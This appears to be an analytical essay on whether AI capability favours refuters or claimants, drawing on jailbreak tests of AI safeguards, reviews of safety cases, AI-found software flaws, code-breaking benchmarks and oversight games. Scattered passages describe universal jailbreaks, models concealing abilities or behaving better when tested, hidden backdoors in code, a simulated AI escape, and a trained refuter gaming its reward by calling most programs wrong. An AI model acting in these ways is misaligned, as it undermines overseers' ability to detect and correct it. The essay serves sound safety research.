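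In 2009, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich observed that an intruder who wants to stay inside a network has to avoid leaving any sign that the defender would notice, because the defender needs to notice only one. If each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of giving the intruder away, the chance of finishing all 20 unseen is about 12%.

So the saying fits a thief who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and guesses at them on their own computer. It also fits someone attacking an AI model they have downloaded, because nobody else sees the failed attempts. It fits an intruder in a bank's network much less well.

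### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

A judge can check an attack by running it. If a tester says that a certain message crashes a server, the judge can send the message to a copy of the server and see whether it crashes, without understanding why. The judge does have to run the attack, not just look at it. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on software, counted more than 14,000 *exploits* (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for flaws catalogued in 2025, and much of the AI-written code among them did not work or was fake.

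A failed attack doesn't show that the defence will stop other attacks. If 3,000 attempts all fail, and future attempts are random draws from the same kinds of attack, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 will succeed. But those failures don't put any limit on how well an attack based on a new idea will work.

Anthropic tested a safeguard that used separate AI classifiers to screen what people asked a model and what it answered. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a way of getting the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one. Anthropic then put a version of the system online for a week in February 2025 as a challenge with eight levels. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed every level,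 one with a universal jailbreak. The two tests used different questions, so the second result doesn't contradict the first, but it does show that 3,000 hours of unsuccessful searching guarantee little about a safeguard's security.

The prototype in the first test had also refused too many harmless requests. A defender can always stop more attacks by refusing more, just as a refuter can catch every bad plan by condemning all plans. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unprotected model, and in automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still need only 16 for an even chance of success. The safeguard's value therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to think of a really different attempt and on what happens to people who keep trying.

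For this reason, testers often report how long experts needed to defeat a safeguard. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on the earlier model, and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, on the later one. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

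Seven hours is enough to deter a casual user, but not a determined group with the right skills. The figure also covers only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once someone shares it, others can use it without repeating the search, and protection depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

### Arguing that a model is safe

The claim that a whole AI model is safe covers much more than one safeguard. Part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely, and that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has not overlooked an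 important way for things to go wrong. One demonstration of a concealed ability would badly damage this argument, but nothing equally short could establish it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough for it to be high. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

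The reviewers objected that Anthropic's search might not have found a dangerous model if there was one, though they hadn't found one themselves. This is a reasonable way to refute a safety case, because the refuter can attack the step from "we found nothing" to "there is nothing" without a working attack. Beth Barnes, one of the reviewers, had met the same difficulty in her work on obfuscated arguments.

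Researchers can test a search by planting a problem and seeing whether the search finds it, as the *BMJ* did with its reviewers. Anthropic drew on its experience with training processes that were adversarial by design, but concluded from it only that unknown pervasive misalignment was "somewhat unlikely", and needed other evidence to reach "very unlikely". Unlike manuscripts and computer networks, models may recognise a test and behave better during it, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its main disagreement was over how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect misalignment in a model that might know it was being watched.

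Anthropic also had some control over what the judge saw. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the case would have looked stronger to an outsider than it was. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

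METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could easily show the miscount to anyone with the survey data, but showing that the whole argument was weak was harder because it meant explaining, for example, that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

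METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. By its review in May, though, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. Months of public use are a much larger search than any red team could do. But this evidence arrives only after release, too late to prevent an accident, and it doesn't cover the next model.

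An argument from limited capability also has to be made again whenever models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report with much better access to private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

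### When the bug report is the dubious claim

People who look for flaws in software are refuters, but a report of a flaw is also a claim that somebody has to check, which can take a lot of work. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, has only a small team to handle security reports. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), project lead Daniel Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people, for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours.

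The curl project had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real security flaws and charged them nothing for false alarms. AI let people write plausible reports very quickly. Suppose a report takes ten minutes to write and one in 50 earns $1,000. The sender would earn $120 an hour on average, while the project would have to investigate 49 false alarms for every real flaw. By 2025, fewer than one report in 20 was real, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

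Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders did little because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Like the penalties for spurious objections in debate, bans and shaming work only if the refuter can't escape them, and an anonymous reporter easily can. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

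Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In March, the project returned to HackerOne, where it had run the bounty. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that AI-written junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Of these, 15% to 16% identified confirmed security flaws, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Almost all the reporters seemed to be using AI.

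Ending the payments probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't explain why so many good reports arrived. Better AI tools are the more likely explanation. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend.

The improvement made more work for the maintainers. For every 100 reports the project used to get, of which at most five were real, it now gets 200, of which about 31 are real. The team has twice as many reports to check and at least six times as many flaws to repair. It also gets detailed duplicates, since people using similar tools find the same flaw. The team can close a wrong report by explaining why it is wrong, but a correct one needs a repair that works without breaking anything else. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 security flaws in 2026,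 a record for the project, and worried that some projects wouldn't cope without more maintainers.

### More flaws than anyone can repair

The same thing happened across the software industry in 2026. Security researchers list publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that new entries were running more than 46% above forecast, and that the forecasters now expected roughly 66,000 for the year. The year's total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

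Attackers used very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of real attacks on 495 flaws between January and June. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and Clubic reports that the share was still near 1.4% in November. Of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI, VulnCheck (2026) could confirm attacks on only 14, or 1.3%.

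If attackers exploit a steady share of known flaws, the number they exploit grows as the total grows. At 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, they would exploit about 1,400, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

Attackers exploit about one in 71 of the flaws in the catalogue. That low share helps defenders only if they can tell which flaws attackers will choose, because ignoring all of them would be dangerous. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of security research, told CyberScoop that "defenders don't know what to pay attention to". She was talking about 2025, when there were fewer than half as many new flaws.

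The clearest evidence that finding flaws has outpaced later steps such as confirming and repairing them comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published entries in the catalogue, and only one of those to a real attack. The rest weren't necessarily false. Some may be duplicates or harmless bugs, and others may still be waiting to be confirmed or repaired, since researchers usually keep a flaw secret until it is fixed.

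A later count shows the backlog more directly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% therefore had a recorded fix. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't show as fixed, but a large backlog would remain even if they had fixed several times as many.

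AI can also help with the later steps. It can write a program that triggers the reported flaw, which leaves the maintainer much less to check, and it can propose a repair. But a proposed repair is another plan, and a maintainer who accepts it is trusting that it removes the flaw and breaks nothing. Once the repair is released, everyone who runs the software still has to install it, which Stenberg expected to take even longer.

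### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders both get better tools, which side gains depends on how much both are already investing, even though an attacker needs only one flaw. They represent a conflict with a *contest success function*, a formula that gives the attacker's chance of winning from the resources each side puts in. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits while investment is low and the defender benefits once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

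In an invasion across a long border, a few guards can't stop a few raiders from slipping between them, but once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, extra attackers have no gap to use.

A small calculation shows how the same pattern can arise with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search equally hard, and each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs everything they find. A flaw is then open to attack if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that at least one of the ten is open is

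$$1 - \big(1 - p(1-p)\big)^{10}$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of open flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

At first, more searching mostly helps the attacker find flaws the defender has missed. Past the halfway point, the defender has found nearly every flaw, and most of those the attacker finds are ones the defender has already fixed. The attacker still needs only one successful attack, but has fewer and fewer flaws left to exploit.

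*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that such effects may help predict what happens when AI scales up abilities people already have. Software flaws in 2026 look like a good example, but one big difference from the calculation is that defenders no longer repair everything they find.

If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them, a flaw is open with probability *p*(1 − *p*/2). This keeps rising as both sides search harder, so more searching never begins to favour the defender. The average number of open flaws is 3.75 when each side finds half of them, and almost exactly 5 when each side finds 99%. Even if defenders repair nine out of ten in time, about one flaw stays open at the bottom of the table, compared with 0.1 when they repair every flaw they find in time.

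The calculation also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same AI tool, they will tend to find the same ones, as the duplicates at curl suggest. This overlap helps a defender who repairs flaws quickly, because the attacker is left with very little that is new, but it hurts a slow defender, because the attacker probably knows about each flaw still waiting to be repaired. Stenberg expected criminals to use the same tools to find flaws before projects had the time and people to fix them.

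Programmers also keep adding new flaws, both with new features and with the repairs themselves. This is a reason to doubt a suggestion Stenberg mentions, that AI discovery of flaws may level off within a few years, as happened with *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds software random input until something breaks. Defenders will stay in the lower half of the table only if they can search new code as thoroughly as old code before they release it.

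## Which side gains as capability grows

In 2026, better AI tools helped people find software flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. As AI systems improve, refuters in other fields may gain in the same way, though one can reasonably argue that claimants will gain more.

### The argument for the refuter

The argument that refuters gain as capability grows has three premises. First, the skill that builds plans also finds flaws in them, so refuters get better whenever claimants do. Second, showing a flaw takes little work once a refuter has found it. Third, the judge recognises the flaw when the refuter points to it. If all three are true, people can supervise an AI system much stronger than themselves by having another strong system try to refute its plans.

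A weakness in any one premise limits the whole argument. If a refuter finds a flaw in 90% of flawed plans, can show 90% of the flaws it finds, and the judge recognises 90% of those, the judge rejects only 73% of the flawed plans. A more capable refuter can raise the first figure and perhaps the second, but the third depends on the judge.

#### Breaking wrong programs

Programming contests are a convenient way to test whether the same skill is used to build and to refute. Nearly every wrong program has an input for which it gives the wrong answer, crashes or takes too long, and the refuter's job is to supply one.

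In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini was much better at writing correct programs than at proving incorrect ones wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) introduced REFUTE, a test that asks language models to prove 324 incorrect programs wrong. o3-mini succeeded on fewer than 9% of them, though it could solve an estimated 48% of the underlying problems from scratch.

Models have since become far better at breaking programs. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) used 1,046 programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. Each had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview broke 44% of them with one attempt per program. Four months later, *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of the same programs and the best model tested broke 77%.

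Models that are better at solving problems also seem to be better at breaking programs. Xu and colleagues ranked eight models on both tasks, and the two rankings differed only in the order of two versions of GPT-5. *CodeHacker* (2026) also found a large gap between reasoning models and other models at breaking programs. But Xu and colleagues consider the skills partly separate, and REFUTE shows that a single model can be much better at one than the other.

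It is harder to say whether refuting is now easier than solving. Gemini solved 39% of Xu and colleagues' problems, slightly less than the share of programs it broke, but the two tasks used different sets of problems. It solved 94% of the easiest problems and 19% of the hardest, so a different mix could easily have put solving ahead.

The models also had an advantage that refuters usually lack, because all 1,046 programs were wrong. In Deng and colleagues' test, a small Qwen model called 88% of them wrong but could break only 11%. On the harder problems in a second test, where a third of the programs were correct, its verdicts were right 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every program wrong.

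A fairer test uses programs that nobody knows to be wrong. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that had passed every available test, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them over repeated attempts. The proportion is probably lower elsewhere, because they chose problems where users had often found faults before, but the result is still impressive for the refuter.

Repeated attempts helped a great deal but were expensive. Gemini broke 93 of 100 sampled programs with up to 100 attempts at each. Xu and colleagues estimate that a thorough search with the cheaper GPT-OSS model would cost about $1 per program, or $100,000 a year for all the programs people submit to the site. Running the site's ordinary tests costs less than $500 a year. Searching for new witnesses would therefore cost about 200 times as much as checking programs against the witnesses people have already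 found.

A witness can also refute more than one plan. When a user finds an input that breaks one program, the site adds it to the tests and runs it on every other program that has full marks for that problem.

#### From finding to showing

A refuter can understand a flaw and still fail to produce a witness. Deng and colleagues trained a refuter called Arbiter, and three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of its explanations. Arbiter supplied a witness, an input that broke the program, in 72% of the cases where its explanation was correct and 10% of the cases where its explanation was wrong or empty.

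An honest refuter is easier to train when it can produce a witness, such as an input that breaks a program. Deng and colleagues first rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by calling most of them wrong, and it almost stopped running tests. They then gave three quarters of the reward for an input that broke the program. With this reward, the share of wrong programs the model could break rose from 41% to 63%. The refuters that Kenton and colleagues trained could win votes with quibbles, but a quibble can't earn the reward for breaking a program.

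Many flaws can't be shown with evidence that a program can test. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. They compared how well a model could recognise a flawed summary with how well it could point out the flaw. Larger models did not clearly close the gap. They took this to mean that even large models may detect problems that they don't put into words.

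#### From showing to recognising

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws. They asked some people to write summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw, and others to find as many faults as they could. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% when shown eight criticisms written by a model. The help didn't noticeably lower the readers' standards, since the summary writers considered 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers.

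That is a useful improvement, but the readers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The figures don't separate flaws the model failed to mention from flaws it described but a reader dismissed.

Recognition can also fail when the refuter is right, since some judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment checked less once they had a refuter to listen to. A more capable refuter does less to ensure recognition than to ensure either of the other two premises.

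### What the Jacobian counterexample shows

All three premises held for the Jacobian conjecture. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the map that refuted it would have been so hard to find by brute force. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have had terms of degree up to 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to be zero, but three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

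Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to see why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can come from such a product in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear one, and these correspond to the three points that the map sends to the same output. The rest of the construction restricts the pairs of polynomials so that three ordinary coordinates describe them. Tao admits he has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for why this last step works.

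A post on X was enough to show the map, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the post's casual tone. A reader could check the map without knowing how Claude Fable had helped to find it or whether the model was trustworthy. Greater capability helped the refuter enormously here without requiring a more capable judge.

The counterexample still does not refute every version of the conjecture. Ramos and colleagues extended it to all dimensions from three upwards by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, but the two-dimensional case remains open. A claimant can therefore defend only that case, and a refuter then has to search for a new counterexample.

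Even in mathematics, a false claim may have no counterexample that anyone can check directly. The logarithmic integral, an estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number, is slightly too high for every large number that people have tested by counting. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that this isn't always so, but the smallest known exceptions are near 10³¹⁶, where nobody could count the primes. To check the result, readers have to follow his argument, as with Lucas's proof about 2⁶⁷ − 1.

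Most plans outside mathematics are even further from having a short witness. Suppose a company wants to open 50 shops, and the refuter believes demand will be too low to cover the rent. A more capable refuter may make a better forecast, but the judge then has two forecasts and no quick way to tell which is better. The company will find out only after it has spent the money. Similarly, in an obfuscated argument, a more capable refuter may be more certain that there is an error but still not know where it is.

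The example also involves some selection bias. People heard about this search because it succeeded. If the conjecture had been true, or every counterexample too long to write down, the same effort would have produced nothing to post.

Claimants also gain where a computer can do the checking. As of October 2026, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can write machine-checked proofs. The large advantage in mathematics belongs to whichever side is right, because that side can show that it is right in a form that requires little trust.

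### The argument for the claimant

The same growth in skill may instead favor the claimant. Stronger systems make errors that are harder to find, and they are more persuasive when defending a bad plan. The judge's ability stays roughly the same, because people don't get better at reading proofs when models improve.

Saunders and colleagues found some support for the idea that errors become subtler. The share of summaries in which their reviewers could find no fault was below 15% for the weakest models and above 30% for the best. Much of this difference arose because the better models wrote better summaries. But among summaries with a known fault, those by larger models were also harder for a model of a given size to criticise.

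As the models grew larger, their skill at criticism improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. When each model criticised its own summaries, the larger models gave helpful criticisms more often. Saunders and colleagues warned that they had no strong reason to think this was a fundamental trend, and that it might disappear if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the criticisms. The summaries were also not written to hide anything, whereas a dishonest claimant's arguments would be.

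*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could insert a hidden fault, or backdoor, into a program without other models spotting it. More capable inserting models succeeded more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape notice. The backdoors were often obvious to people, so the experiment is little evidence about careful sabotage in a large project.

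*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that AI has become persuasive. It found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A claimant with this skill would be a serious problem for a human refuter. If the refuter is also an AI system, both sides have the skill, and the result depends on whether persuasiveness helps the side that is right more than the side that is wrong.

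In 2024, Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several possible arguments and keeping the one that a model predicted a judge would find most convincing. As the debaters on both sides became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. But these judges couldn't see the text under discussion, so persuasion may have helped partly by bringing out evidence. That is a good reason not to expect the same result when everyone already has the evidence.

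A human judge can use AI tools to keep up. This helps with arithmetic and with programs, where the tool can run a test. In a dispute over whether a business forecast is sensible, the judge has to decide whether to believe the tool, which is much like deciding whether to believe the refuter.

### Three ways capability can grow

Which side gains depends on who improves. The claimant and refuter may improve together, as when both are copies of the same new model. Only the claimant may improve, as when an old monitoring system has to supervise a new model. Or both may improve while the judge stays fixed, which is likely when the judge is a person.

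A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every plan starts with ten flaws. The claimant looks for them and repairs each one they find. The refuter then searches the finished plan and shows the judge one of the flaws that remain, if they find any. Each search is independent, and the judge rejects the plan if they recognise the flaw. For every 100 plans, the results are:

| Who improves | Chance the claimant finds a given flaw | Chance the refuter finds it | Chance the judge recognises a shown flaw | Plans still flawed | Flawed plans accepted |
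|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 100% | 99.9 | 6 |
| Both sides | 90% | 90% | 100% | 65 | 4 |
| Both sides, further | 99% | 99% | 100% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Only the claimant | 90% | 50% | 100% | 65 | 25 |
| Only the claimant, further | 99% | 50% | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Starting point, weaker judge | 50% | 50% | 60% | 99.9 | 43 |
| Both sides, same weaker judge | 90% | 90% | 60% | 65 | 28 |
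| Both sides, further | 99% | 99% | 60% | 10 | 4 |

When only the claimant improves, the number of flawed plans that the judge accepts first rises from 6 to 25, even though fewer plans are flawed. At the start, a plan has five flaws left on average, and the refuter only has to find one. After the improvement, the average is one, and a refuter who finds half of all flaws will often miss it. The number of flawed plans accepted falls again once the claimant is so careful that few plans have any flaws.

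With the weaker judge, the number of bad plans that get through still falls from 43 to 4 when both sides improve. But at that point the refuter finds a flaw in 99% of the flawed plans, and the judge accepts about 40% of them anyway. Getting better at finding flaws would barely change that share.

The calculation assumes that the claimant wants to remove flaws. A dishonest claimant would keep a flaw that the refuter is unlikely to find, so very capable claimants may never produce the reassuring numbers. The calculation also assumes that the two sides miss different flaws. If they are copies of one model and miss the same flaws, the refuter finds none of the remaining flaws. The judge then accepts all 65 flawed plans in the second row and all 10 in the third.

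Claimants already use refuters to improve their plans. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B use Arbiter's criticisms to revise its programs for the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its expected score was 385, above the gold-medal threshold of 361, compared with 335 when it had only the official judge's feedback and the same limit on submissions. A better refuter can therefore also make claimants better, and the flaws that remain are the ones the refuter missed.

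#### Four games of oversight

To measure what happens when one side is stronger, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a possibly stronger opponent. They gave each model a chess-style rating in each role and compared these ratings with its rating for general ability. They then used the fitted ratings to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 91% of the points.

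| Game | What the overseer does | Which role gained more from general ability | Success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges between two debaters | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

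The success rates account for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Even with this chain, oversight usually failed in three of the four games. The rate was much higher for debate, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing between the two sides.

In Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents hardly improved, yet the overseers had the lowest success rate. Presumably the opponents started well ahead. We can't infer from which side gains more from capability which side is winning now, or how long the other would take to catch up.

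The debate result is evidence about judges more than about refuters. Engels and colleagues counted the judge as the overseer and both debaters as opponents. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable debaters made little difference to the outcome, while more capable judges chose correctly more often. On one other set of questions, more capable judges didn't help much either. If this pattern is general, improving both sides but not the judge will achieve little in disputes of this kind.

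The experiment is also a year and a half old, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The ratings apply to those models in those games, so it would be unwise to use 9.4% or 51.7% as an estimate for any real system.

### The four fields compared

Chess, debate, peer review and red-teaming divide the work differently, so growth in capability affects them differently. The last column of the table is a judgement about what happens as AI systems improve and human judges don't. It is least certain for debate, where experimental results conflict.

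| Field | Making | Finding | Showing | Checking | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Low for a single plan; high if every reply needs an answer | Sometimes decades for people; low for a modern program in most positions | One reply, plus an answer to each defence | Minutes for a good player; often too hard for a beginner | Towards the refuter, if the judge can use a chess program or watch the line played out |
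| Debate | Low when the debate follows only one line of a long argument | Sometimes too high for either side | Low for a single wrong step; high for a doubt about the whole argument | One step, which may still take a person hours | Depends on the judge: towards the refuter if the judge checks objections, unclear otherwise |
| Peer review | Months or years, but falling with AI | High for people, who give it about two hours; low for AI on many errors, though it misses omissions | Low for a wrong sum or a false lemma; high for a poor design | High when a review contains dozens of objections | Towards the refuter for errors visible in the paper; little change for design flaws |
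| Red-teaming | High, because the defence has to cover every route | Falling for software; rising from minutes to hours for one developer's AI safeguards | Low for a working attack; high for a doubt about the tests | Low when the judge can run the attack | Towards the refuter in software, where repairs lag behind; towards the claimant for some AI safeguards |
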